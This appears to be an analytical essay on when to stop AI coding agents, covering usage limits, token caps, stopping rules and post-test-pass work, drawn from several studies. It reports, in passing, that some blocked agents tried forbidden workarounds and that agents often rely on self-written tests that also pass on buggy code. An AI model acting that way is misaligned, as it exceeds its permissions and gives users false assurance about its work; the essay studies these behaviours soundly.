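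A limit can also make people run agents for longer. Unused allowance expires at the reset, so a subscriber who still has a third of the week's allowance an hour before the weekly reset has little reason to stop a doubtful run, and may start jobs that would not otherwise be worth doing. Just before a five-hour reset, the same reasoning holds only for people who never come close to the weekly limit, because the extra work still counts against it.

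### The hidden price of an allowance

Suppose a user has 20 units of allowance left until the reset, and a doubtful run needs 10 more to finish. The user also has two other tasks, worth $30 and $20, that need 10 units each. If the user stops the run, both tasks fit within the allowance. If the run continues, only one fits, and the user will choose the $30 task. Continuing therefore costs the user the $20 task, though the bill doesn't change.

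The cost depends on how much allowance is left:

| Units left | Value of other tasks if the run stops | Value of other tasks if it continues | Hidden price of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| 20 | $50 | $30 | $20 |
| 10 | $30 | $0 | $30 |

If the doubtful run would be worth $40 when finished, a user with 20 units left should continue only if its chance of success exceeds 50%, leaving aside the time spent watching it. A metered customer who pays $3 for the same work should continue if the chance exceeds 7.5%. A usage limit can therefore give a user a much stronger reason to stop than a bill does, even when using the allowance costs nothing extra.

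Several things lower the hidden price of finishing the run. If ten units of work cost $3 in usage credits, the user can finish the run, buy credits for the $20 task and lose only $3. If that task can wait until after the reset, when there will be room for it, the user loses only the value of doing it sooner. A saved reset also lowers the price, though a user who spends it now won't have it later.

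Claude Code reports the share of the allowance used, but users have to guess how much a run will need, and the same percentage may not cover the same amount of work for everyone. On 22 October the research firm SemiAnalysis compared two Max 20x accounts using the same model. According to CafeF, one had a five-hour allowance about 19% larger than the other's and a weekly allowance about 20% smaller.

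Broadband customers respond to a hidden cost that economists call a shadow price. *Usage-Based Pricing and Demand for Residential Broadband* (Nevo, Turner and Williams, 2016) studied households that paid a fixed monthly fee for a data allowance and an extra charge for use beyond it. A gigabyte within the allowance added nothing to the bill by itself, but made the household more likely to exceed the allowance later. Subscribers responded to this hidden price as it changed during the month. In the paper's simulations, charging for use mainly eliminated traffic that customers valued little.

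The comparison with agents is imperfect. Broadband customers who used up their allowance could still buy more data, so they resemble subscribers with usage credits more than subscribers who are blocked. Households can also cut back in small steps, such as watching one fewer film, while half of an agent's run may be useless. The study makes it plausible that people ration an allowance before it runs out, but it can't show whether they do so by halting agents or by not starting them.

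### Whether a limit catches bad runs

A usage limit stops a run when the user's total consumption reaches the limit, and most of that consumption may have come from other work. Suppose 30 of every 100 runs would fail if left alone. If the limit stops runs regardless of their quality, about 30% of the runs it stops would have failed, the same rate as among all runs.

Failing runs tend to use more tokens than successful ones, which somewhat raises their share of the runs that a usage limit cuts off. A run that uses twice as many tokens is twice as likely to be under way when the allowance runs out. If 30 of 100 runs would fail, and failing runs use 1.5 times as many tokens as successful ones, the 30 count as 45 against 70 successful runs, so failures make up 45/115, or 39%, of the runs cut off. If failing runs use twice as many tokens, the share is 60/130, or 46%. In both cases, most of the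 runs cut off would have succeeded.

A malfunctioning agent can strengthen the link between malfunction and interruption by using up the allowance itself, for example by starting dozens of subagents that repeat the same search. But it can also finish before reaching the limit. If it wastes 70% of the allowance in the morning, the limit may end a sound run in the afternoon instead.

Anthropic's past changes show that when a usage limit ends a run can have little to do with the quality of the work. Under the peak-hours rule, the same run might have been cut off at 8 a.m. Pacific time but completed if started at noon. The faults that Anthropic corrected in November could have ended runs early for subscribers who had allowance left. Anthropic's advice on saving usage attributes almost every complaint about using up a limit by lunchtime to five habits, including not clearing the conversation between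 tasks. The company published no data to support this, but a long leftover conversation would make both good and bad runs use more of the allowance.

Early stops should catch more failures than forced ones, because users can choose the run that looks least promising. But when continuing a run would displace valuable work, a stop is a less reliable sign that the run would have failed. If a user judges the odds correctly and stops only runs with less than a 7.5% chance of success, at least 92.5% of the stopped runs would have failed. If the threshold is 50%, the user also stops runs with a 40% chance of success, and 40 of every 100 of those would have succeeded. The user is still right to stop them, because a 40% chance of $40 is worth $16 and the displaced task is worth $20.

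A forced stop does lasting harm only if nobody resumes the run. If the user continues after the reset, the limit delays a run that succeeds and saves nothing on one that fails. There appear to be no published data on how often subscribers wait, buy credits, start again from scratch or give up. Anthropic estimated that under 5% of subscribers would reach the new weekly limits, but that estimate doesn't cover what they did afterwards. Public session logs are a poor substitute because they tend to miss abandoned sessions.

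The end of the five-hour limit on Ultra offers a way to measure how often the limit ended runs for good. CafeF reported that Anthropic was removing it in stages, so for a while some Ultra subscribers had the limit and others didn't. If it had ended many runs for good, the share of unfinished sessions should have fallen first among the subscribers who lost the limit first. The comparison would have to exclude new accounts, which kept the limit until Anthropic verified them and probably use agents differently from established ones.

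## An experiment that stopped agents at a fixed token budget

A usage limit cuts off whichever run is under way, but a token cap applies to a single run and ends it after a fixed number of tokens. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, by Nabi, Alam and colleagues at Louisiana Tech University, describes an experiment with 5,835 runs, some with a cap and some without. The experiment also tested whether telling the agent about the cap helps.

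### Short repairs with and without a cap

In each task of the main experiment, the agent received a short, faulty Python function and returned a complete corrected version. The software ran this version against hidden tests, reported how many it had passed, and let the agent try again, up to ten attempts in total. The agent had no other tools, so it could not open files or run commands. The main model was Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model that the team ran in compressed form on ordinary processors. The team also tested a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, for comparison.

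To set the cap, the team ran 28 practice tasks without one and chose a number high enough to cover the first attempt at every task, 766 tokens. The medium cap was twice that, 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Each attempt's count included the whole context, and tokens the agent had already read counted in full. The software ended the run if the next attempt might not fit under the cap.

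The main comparison covered 136 functions with four runs each, so every condition had 544 runs:

| Condition | Sentence added to the instructions | Cap enforced | Resolution rate | Tokens per run | Runs stopped at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 | – |
| Budget stated only | Budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 | – |
| Silent cap | None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 | 253 |
| Cap with neutral sentence | Neutral | Yes | 60.7% | 602 | 214 |
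| Announced cap | Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 | 229 |

The silent cap cut the resolution rate by 20 percentage points and the average number of tokens by 94%.

### How many of the stopped runs would have failed

Nabi and colleagues do not estimate how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded, but we can calculate it from their totals. With the silent cap, 291 runs succeeded and the other 253 all ended at the cap. Without a cap, 400 runs succeeded and 144 failed. A silent cap changes nothing until it ends the run, so it cannot turn a failure into a success. If we treat the two conditions as the same 544 runs with and without a cap, the 253 stops must include all 144 failures, and the other 109 stops were false:

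| | Would have succeeded | Would have failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the cap | 109 | 144 | 253 |
| Succeeded within the cap | 291 | 0 | 291 |
| Total | 400 | 144 | 544 |

By this calculation, 57% of the stopped runs would have failed, about twice the 26% failure rate across all runs. The other 43% were false stops, which ended 27% of the runs that would have succeeded.

The cap stopped every failing run only because the agent hardly ever quit on its own before solving the task. Of the 144 failures in runs without the cap, 136 ended at a 40,000-token ceiling that the team had set for all runs, so any lower cap would have stopped those runs too. No successful run reached the cap, which implies that a run ended as soon as one version passed every test. The cap therefore prevented none of the work that agents do after they have solved a task, which is the subject of *Termination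 Lag* (2026).

The 109 is a net figure. The team ran the two conditions separately, and an agent's answers vary from one run to the next, so the individual false stops can't be identified. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in the resolution rate is 15.4 to 25.0 percentage points, which corresponds to 84 to 136 false stops, or between a third and just over half of all stops. In the two conditions with the budget sentence, the cap stopped 229 runs and reduced successes from 416 to 315, which gives a second estimate of 101 false stops, or 44%. Both estimates may be too low, because some of the runs that reached 40,000 tokens might have succeeded with more.

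The share of catches also depends on how often the agent fails anyway. Qwen3-4B solved 4 of 36 tasks without a cap and none of 108 with one. At the uncapped success rate, about 96 of the 108 stopped runs would have failed anyway, so about 89% of the stops were catches even though the cap did not distinguish good runs from bad ones.

### Why the cap looks efficient and the lost successes were still cheap

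The silent cap reduced the number of tokens per solved task roughly twelvefold, from 13,720 to 1,179. But the tokens used beyond the cap were not all wasted, because the uncapped runs produced 109 more successes. They used 5.15 million more tokens in total than the capped runs, so each extra success took about 47,000 tokens. The two conditions with the budget sentence give almost the same figure.

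An extra success therefore took about 40 times as many tokens as a success within the cap, but those 47,000 tokens would still cost only 6 to 47 cents, depending on the mix of input and output. That estimate uses the GPT-5 prices that Bai and colleagues list, $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The cap lowers the average number of tokens per success because it keeps only the repairs that the agent gets right in an attempt or two, but that average leaves out the value of the other repairs.

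Without the token cap, the 253 runs it stopped would each have used about 20,000 more tokens on average, costing at most 20 cents, and had a 43% chance of success. At those odds, continuing is worthwhile if a finished repair is worth more than about 47 cents. If the repair is worth $40, continuing is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 0.5%. A user who has to wait for the result also spends time, and at $60 an hour, twelve seconds of waiting costs as much as the extra tokens.

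Most of the extra tokens went to runs that failed anyway. If the 136 runs that reached the ceiling used about 35,000 tokens each, they account for 4.8 of the 5.5 million tokens in the uncapped condition. The other 408 runs would then have averaged about 1,800 tokens, only slightly more than the cap. A cap of several thousand tokens would probably have kept most of the successes and avoided most of the waste. This is consistent with the results on the team's smaller set of 18 short programs, where the resolution rate rose from 63.0% with a cap of one attempt to 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four.

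These figures come from small, compressed models working on functions short enough to rewrite in a single reply. Caps may reduce performance more on unfamiliar code. The team renamed the functions in some tasks, which made them harder for the model to recognise from its training data. With the neutral sentence in place, the cap then lowered performance by 25.0 points, compared with 15.8 on the same tasks with the original names.

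### Telling the agent about its budget

Nabi and colleagues expected agents that knew their budget to do at least as well as agents that didn't, and to waste less. Agents with the announced cap did solve 4.4 percentage points more tasks than agents with the silent cap. But agents given the neutral sentence, where they read only that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations, solved 7.2 points more than agents with the silent cap. The resolution rate with the announced budget was thus 2.8 points lower than with the neutral sentence, with a confidence interval from −6.2 to +0.7. At a tighter cap of about one attempt, it was 4.2 points lower. Repeating the remaining budget before every attempt made no difference. Agents solved 58.0% of tasks with the reminder and 58.7% with an irrelevant line in the same place.

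It is unclear why an irrelevant sentence helped so much. Any change to the instructions may shift a model's answers, or the mention of an evaluation may have mattered. The team tried only one neutral wording.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that telling agents about their budget improved their results. They limited the number of tool calls and, after each call, showed the agent how many it had used and had left. They also gave it advice, such as to explore broadly while the budget was high and to check a single fact when it was nearly gone. On the same 500 software repairs that Bai and colleagues used, with a limit of 50 calls, the display raised Gemini 3 Flash's resolution rate from 36.8% to 55.4% at almost the same cost. The gains were smaller in web research, where three models improved by 1 to 2 points on one set of difficult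 questions.

The designs differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. An agent can count its tool calls but, as Nabi and colleagues point out, has no reliable way to count its tokens. An agent told it has 50 calls can adjust, for example by reading fewer files and starting on the fix sooner. The agent in the repair loop had to return a complete function every time, so it could do little except write less. Liu and colleagues also used larger commercial models. The advice alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because adding "Plan your work and stay within this budget" did not help in the repair loop.

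Some of the gain Liu and colleagues found may be unrelated to budgets, because they did not test a neutral text of similar length. If irrelevant text alone added 7.2 points, as it did in the repair loop, the gain at 50 calls would shrink from 18.6 points to 11.4, and the 7-point gain at 70 calls would disappear.

Their results without the display also show what a cap does to longer tasks:

| Limit on tool calls | Resolution rate | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
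|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 18.5 cents | 50 cents |
| 60 | 53.2% | 20.4 cents | 38 cents |
| 70 | 63.0% | 21.6 cents | 34 cents |

The last column is our calculation. Each extra success from raising the limit cost only about 12 cents, so here too the successes lost to a tighter limit would have been cheap to obtain. But a tighter limit raised the average cost per solved task, the opposite of its effect on the short repairs of Nabi and colleagues. In those repairs, the first reply could already be correct. An agent working on a large project may need dozens of calls to find a fault, and a limit that stops it before the fix wastes all of them. A tight limit therefore lowers the average cost when most successes come early and raises it when they come late.

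### Whether high spending is a sign of failure

A token cap helps detect failing runs only if they use more tokens than successful ones. Bai and colleagues' models generally used more tokens on the hardest problems. But when the team ranked the four attempts at each problem by cost, the resolution rate rose modestly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off. High token use therefore suggested a difficult problem, but an expensive attempt was not clearly more likely to fail than a cheap attempt at the same problem.

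Users can't easily correct for difficulty, because agents can use many tokens on tasks that look easy to people. Expert estimates of how long each repair would take a developer had only a modest rank correlation with token use, 0.32. Of the repairs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair expected to take over an hour.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, looked for early signs of failure in 147,002 recorded runs. They trained several models to predict a run's outcome from its first part, using features such as repeated commands, error messages and the number of files opened. The models could tell difficult tasks from easy ones. But for a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, their predictions after 20,000 tokens rated the successful one higher about half the time, which is no better than chance.

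The researchers then simulated a user who stops unpromising runs and starts again, with a limit of 75,000 tokens across both attempts. In all four combinations of model and agent software, letting the first run continue solved more tasks and used fewer tokens on average. A new attempt had to repeat the exploration with fewer tokens left. The simulation does not cover a user who restarts with better instructions or keeps the first attempt's edits.

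Failed runs can also use many more tokens than successful ones at the same task. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested seven agent programs and five models on one software task. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, and the median completed run used 81,510. But some combinations of program and model may have used more tokens and also failed more often, in which case the difference is weak evidence about how failed and successful runs of the same agent compare.

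### Stopping rules that examine the run

Software can also monitor what the agent is doing. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on finished runs to estimate the risk of failure from an agent's three most recent actions and their results. They tested the models on recordings of complete runs.

On 425 software repairs by GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor stopped about 6 of the 119 failing runs and 3 of the 306 successful ones, which lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On a set of more expensive repairs, it lowered the cost per solved task by 24.2% but stopped about 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded (28%), almost the same share that the silent cap stopped in the repair loop.

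Liang and colleagues also tried a rule based only on the number of steps. Among runs that had cost similar amounts so far, it ranked failing runs no better than chance. Large models were sometimes better judges but too expensive. Claude Opus 5 was the best at recognising failing runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its checks cost more than they saved, raising the cost per solved task by 34.7%.

An agent can also estimate its own chances of success. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of puzzles, web research, software repairs and a warehouse simulation. After each turn, they asked the model how much more budget it would need or whether the task had become impossible. Ending a run when the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. That drop is much smaller than the 20 points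 lost in the repair loop, though the tasks and budgets differ. The models' estimates were usually too optimistic. In failed runs, the models still mostly rated the task feasible after using 60% of the budget.

### Spending alerts

The software can alert the user instead of ending the run, and the user then decides whether something is wrong. Bai and colleagues suggest early alerts for large bills but did not test any. The reports of overspending that Khan collected don't show how often people discover a retry loop from the bill.

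How well an alert works depends on how much the cost of healthy runs varies. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) had the model Kimi K3 attempt five software repairs 2,700 times, with different instructions and amounts of reasoning. The cost of repeats with identical settings typically varied by a factor of 1.34. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of repeats cost between 75% and 134% of the usual amount, and the most expensive of four attempts would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. This is close to the factor of two that Bai and colleagues found, and the thirtyfold differences in their data are rare extremes.

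Fewer than one healthy repeat in a hundred would then cost more than twice the usual amount. If one run in a hundred gets stuck in a loop that at least doubles its cost, an alert at twice the usual cost would flag that run and, on average, about one healthy run, so about half the alerts would reveal a fault. The silent cap in the repair loop caught faults at a similar rate, but an alert lets the user check the run before deciding whether to stop it, so a false alarm need not end a good run.

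This works only if the user knows the usual cost, as with a job that an agent repeats every night. When Smékal predicted the cost of a new task from the other four tasks, the typical error was 161%. A single trial run, which cost about 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%. Without a trial, most alerts would probably flag difficult tasks instead of faults. The agents also solved nearly all of Smékal's tasks, so the data can't show whether the unusually expensive repeats were more likely to fail.

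Checking an alert also takes time. At $60 an hour, a one-minute check costs $1, five times the most that was at stake in an average stopped run in the repair loop. But an agent that loops unattended for eight hours at 24 cents a minute spends about $115, so an alert is most useful when nobody is watching. It would still miss a command that hangs, because a hung command uses no tokens.

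## Agents that keep working after their tests pass

A user may think an agent has worked long enough because the bill is rising or because its tests pass. Ten minutes after the tests pass, the agent may still be running more of them. The user might call this dithering, and some of the interruptions that Anthropic labelled "excessive" may have come at such moments. Whether the extra work is wasted depends on its effect on the code, which Yang and colleagues measured in about 6,000 recorded runs by eight open models.

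### Replaying a run and scoring every version

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real Python projects. Programmers call the set of changes made to a project's code a patch, and an agent's patch can change many times during a run. The researchers compared its versions in four steps:

1. Let the agent finish, and save every command it issued and the tokens each request used.
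2. Go back to the original code and execute the saved commands in order, without calling the model. Save the patch after each command.
3. Run the task's hidden tests on every distinct patch. The agent never sees the results.
4. Add up the cost of all requests up to each command.

This shows what patch a run would have submitted if it had been stopped at any given command. If a rule ends a run at command 30, the run submits the patch it had after that command, and its cost is the amount spent up to then. The researchers compare that patch and cost with those at the end of the same run.

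In the cost calculation, a new input token counts as 1 unit, a token read from the cache as 0.1 and an output token as 4. A request that reads 50,000 tokens from the cache, adds 2,000 new input tokens and produces 500 output tokens therefore costs 5,000 + 2,000 + 2,000 = 9,000 units.

Comparing a run with itself removes most of the random variation between attempts. Yang and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-percentage-point change in the resolution rate takes 56 tasks with replay and almost 1,200 with separate runs, which is more than the benchmark contains. The replayed final patch matched the recorded one in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, though this does not prove that every earlier patch matched.

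### What happens after the first pass

A self-test in this study is a command that runs the project's own tests after the agent has changed some code. It passes if the output reports passed tests and no failures. The researchers examined the model Qwen3.6-27B most closely. They ran it in two agent frameworks, which are programs that carry out a model's commands and return the output. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. SWE-agent adds a file viewer and an editor, and prompts the agent to review its work before submitting.

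| Qwen3.6-27B | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a self-test passed | 60% | 90% |
| Further commands after the first pass | 18 | 44 to 51 |
| Share of those runs' cost after the first pass | 42% | 66% |
| Runs that then submitted the same patch | 80–87% | 55–58% |

In mini-SWE-agent, the 18 commands were mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup, and they did not change the patch in at least four out of five runs. In SWE-agent, the model changed its patch again in nearly half of the runs.

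All eight models were open ones that the team ran itself, but commercial models behave similarly. *Termination Lag*, a study from Pennsylvania State University, counted the steps agents took after their patch first passed the hidden tests, whether or not they had tested it themselves. In solved runs, the median share of steps taken after that point was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna, and it ranged from 35% to 60% for two open models across two benchmarks. The open models' context was also 28% to 78% larger at the end than at the first correct patch, so these late steps probably cost more than earlier ones.

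Verification made up about half to two-thirds of the late steps in the Pennsylvania study. Some of it is necessary, because an agent that can't see the hidden tests has to rely on its own checks.

### Stopping at one pass or two

Yang and colleagues tested two simple stopping rules. The first-pass rule submits the patch as soon as a self-test passes. The twice-passed rule waits until the agent's tests pass twice with no change to the patch in between.

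In mini-SWE-agent, the first-pass rule saved 24% to 31% of the cost but lowered the resolution rate by up to 3.9 points. In a replication on 386 new runs, the twice-passed rule saved 23% and lowered the rate by 1.0 point. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat quality as preserved only if the 95% confidence interval excluded a loss of more than 2 points. The interval did not exclude this, so the true loss could exceed 2 points. They had recorded the criterion in a dated internal log, not a public registry.

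The original analysis of the same 386 runs found no loss, and the rule met the criterion. But the scoring software had overlooked changes that the agent marked for saving in Git, the version-control program, and had treated some finished patches as empty. Correcting this raised the score of the complete runs, and the rule no longer met the criterion.

Losing even one percentage point of success matters if the task is valuable. On one set of 178 tasks, the average complete run in mini-SWE-agent cost 175,000 units, or 70 cents at $4 per million new input tokens. If the 386 runs cost about the same, saving 23% is worth 16 cents per run. If a finished repair is worth $40, losing one success in a hundred costs 40 cents per run. By this estimate, the rule loses 24 cents per run when nobody is waiting. If a user's time is worth $60 an hour, 15 seconds of waiting costs about the same amount, so the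 rule can easily be worthwhile for someone who is watching.

The researchers' estimates of the best time to stop also vary. For a task worth 10 million units, or $40 at the same price, the best policy on the 178 tasks was to stop at the first pass. On another 115 tasks in the same framework, the best policy was never to stop early, and in SWE-agent it was to wait for the fourth or fifth pass on one patch. The researchers found these policies using runs they had already scored, so the results may not hold for new tasks.

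An agent can also learn to stop by itself. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on its own runs, each cut off where the twice-passed rule would have ended it. Averaged over six versions of this training, the model cost 30% less to run and lost 1.2 points, and again the data did not rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

### Why the same rule costs more in one framework

A stop can only change the result if the agent would have changed its patch afterwards. Yang and colleagues use this to split the loss into three factors:

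loss in resolution rate = *r* × *u* × *δ*

Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, and *u* is the share of those runs whose final patch would have differed from the one at the stop. The last factor, *δ*, is the net repair per change, which is the share of those differing patches that would have gone from wrong to correct minus the share that would have gone from correct to wrong.

In SWE-agent, the twice-passed rule would stop 880 of every 1,000 runs. If those runs had continued, 352 of them (40%) would have changed their patch, and the changes would have fixed 28 more patches than they broke, a net gain of 0.08 per change. The rule therefore lowers the share of tasks solved by 2.8 percentage points and saves 54% of the cost.

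In mini-SWE-agent the net repair per change was almost the same, at 0.07, but the patch changed in only 10% of stopped runs. The loss over all recorded mini-SWE-agent runs was 0.3 points, which implies that the rule stopped roughly 43% of them. SWE-agent's late revisions were therefore about as useful as mini-SWE-agent's, but the rule cut off far more of them.

An agent's ordinary logs are enough to measure how often a rule would stop it and how often its patch changes afterwards. Measuring the net repair requires hidden tests, and it isn't safe to assume that another model's value applies. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the net repair was −0.18 after two passes and −0.20 after one, so the model's later changes broke more patches than they fixed. The twice-passed rule therefore raised the resolution rate by 0.9 points and saved 13.5% of the cost, while the first-pass rule raised it by 1.7 points and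 saved 19.0%.

The gain is small. DeepSeek had 229 runs, so 0.9 points is about two runs and 1.7 points is about four, and a few different outcomes could have reversed the sign. *Termination Lag* found broader evidence that late edits can do harm. In the settings it examined, 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch later broke it and ended unsolved.

### The most that stopping could save

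Yang and colleagues also calculated the savings if someone who could see the hidden tests ended each successful run as soon as the patch was correct, and each run that would never succeed after its first command. This would save 73% to 90% of the cost without losing a solved task, depending on the model and framework. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent it would save 75%, with 39 points coming from ending successful runs on time and 36 from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded.

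An impatient observer lacks the information to tell when a patch has become correct or whether a run will fail. A patch often becomes correct before the agent has run any test on it, so nothing on the screen shows that it is correct. After one command, a run that will fail looks like one that will succeed, and the attempts by Srinivasan and colleagues to predict failure from the early part of a run suggest that telling them apart doesn't get much easier later. Giving up and trying again wouldn't rescue many tasks either, since a second run succeeded only 16% of the time when the first had failed.

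If the same all-knowing person could stop only at a passing self-test, the saving in mini-SWE-agent would fall from 75% to 25%. For three models, the twice-passed rule achieved about 70% to 75% of that smaller saving, so counting passes captures most of what an observer could gain from passing tests. Larger savings would require knowing that a patch is correct before any test has passed, or that a run will never succeed.

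### Runs that had reached a dead end

Sometimes the screen does show that a run can't succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) created such runs by adding twelve kinds of blockers, one at a time, to 102 solvable repair tasks. Six kinds needed outside help, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. Three prevented testing but still allowed useful edits, two cleared up after a retry, and in one the bug did not exist. Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps.

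For each blocker, the team defined in advance the evidence an agent would need to conclude that it was stuck. In the locked folder example, the agent had to have an edit refused and also either find that it didn't own the folder or fail to change the permissions. Software then marked the step at which each run met the definition.

When only outside help could restore progress, agents collected enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, on average by about step 7.5. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and only a fifth of the runs ended within ten steps. At the average cost and duration of a step in the logs of Zhu and colleagues, 39 steps would cost about $4.30 and take about 18 minutes. About a third of the runs continued until they hit the limit, although the agents could have submitted at any time and reported that they could not verify the work.

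The average hides large differences between models. Chen and colleagues also ran every task with an additional tool that let the agent hand the problem to a person:

| Model | Calls after sufficient evidence | Runs that reached the limit | Same, with the handoff tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
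| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 40.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 48.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 90.4% | 25.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | 87.1% | 13.8% |

Across all models, the tool and its instructions cut the share of runs that reached the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. Some agents without the tool also tried forbidden workarounds after they had enough evidence to stop, which was much rarer among agents with the tool.

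The tool also caused ten premature handoffs. In these runs the fault would have cleared after two failed calls, but the agents gave up without writing any code. Nine of the ten were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A person who interrupts at the first error message would make the same mistake.

Repeated calls are an unreliable sign that an agent is stuck. After the service that executes commands had failed permanently, 79.3% of Kimi K2.5's calls were exact repeats of earlier ones, which an observer would probably notice. Claude Haiku 4.5 made slightly more calls and achieved just as little, but only 5.9% of its calls were exact repeats, so its activity would have looked varied.

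Stopping helps most when someone then removes the obstacle. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-Coder 30B, software reminded the agent of the evidence it had collected and offered it a prepared request for help. Whenever the agent asked for help, a script repaired the environment and let it continue. The reminder raised the share of blocked tasks the agent solved from 7.6% to 21.8%. In an ordinary session, the user could notice the refused edit and unlock the folder without being asked.

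The experiment can't show how often real agents get stuck like this, because the researchers created the obstacles themselves. Of the runs with no blocker, or with one that cleared on retry, 98.5% finished within the 80 steps.

### A person who stops when the tests pass

No human took part in these experiments. The stopping rules used the same commands and test results that a user can often follow on screen, so someone who always waited for the tests to pass twice on an unchanged patch could expect similar results on similar tasks. But users don't follow fixed rules, and someone tired of waiting may stop the agent after one pass or in the middle of an edit.

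Stopping an agent in mid-edit is riskier than stopping it just after its tests pass. In the runs that *Termination Lag* examined, 3% to 31% of agents that had reached a correct patch broke it and later repaired it. A user who stopped such an agent before the repair would be left with the broken version. Even a well-timed stop can leave temporary test scripts behind, because the work agents do after a pass includes cleanup. Yang and colleagues' scoring ignored newly created files, so their results don't reflect these leftover scripts.

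The larger risk is trusting a passing self-test. Hidden tests rejected the patch in about 30% of the runs in which a self-test had passed. Even when the agent had run the file that contains the hidden tests, the patch was wrong 28% of the time. When it had run other project tests, the patch was wrong 40% of the time. Waiting would have corrected few of these mistakes. Only 2% to 6% of mini-SWE-agent runs with a passing self-test had a wrong patch at that point that the agent later fixed. A user who stops the agent once a self-test passes loses little, but still has to check the patch.

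A test can pass without testing the bug. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran during 643 attempts at 110 repairs, then repeated each check on the original, faulty code. Of the passing checks that the researchers could compare, 46.0% also passed on the faulty code, so those checks could not have shown that the bug was gone. When the agent worked without feedback on its checks, it submitted a patch with no better evidence than such checks in 23.8% of its runs.

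Part of the problem is the tests that agents write themselves. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) summarises experiments in which language models often wrote tests that recorded what a program did rather than what it should do, so the tests passed even when the program had bugs. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they counted any successful run of a Python script as a pass, the first-pass rule lost 8.7 points with Qwen3.6-27B.

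A user can apply Xu and Wu's method by hand by running the same test on the code from before the repair. If the test passes there too, passing it is not evidence that the repair worked. The automated version took a median of 11 seconds per run. Telling the agent the result made it less likely to submit when every test it had passed also passed on the old code, but did not detectably change how many bugs it fixed.

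The closest stand-in for a human reviewer in these studies was another copy of Qwen3.6-27B. Yang and colleagues gave it the task description, the current patch and the output of the passing test, and asked whether to submit. Its answer was to continue on 160 of 272 patches that were already correct. Following its answers saved 14.0% of the cost, compared with 20.8% for the twice-passed rule on the same runs. A developer who knows the project might judge better, for example by recognising that the test covers a different function.

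The study priced only tokens and left out the time a user spends reading the patch. Steps in the logs of Zhu and colleagues average 28 seconds, and at that rate the 18 commands after the tests first pass take about eight minutes. A user who stops the agent and spends ten minutes on the checks it would have run saves tokens but no time. Stopping the agent more clearly helps a user who would review the patch just as carefully either way.

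Asking the agent to finish works less well than stopping it. When Yang and colleagues told it in its original instructions to submit once the relevant tests passed, they saved only 8.4% of the cost. They also asked it, at its first passing self-test, whether to submit. It agreed in 6% to 7% of 439 cases, and in most of the others it issued its next test command without answering.
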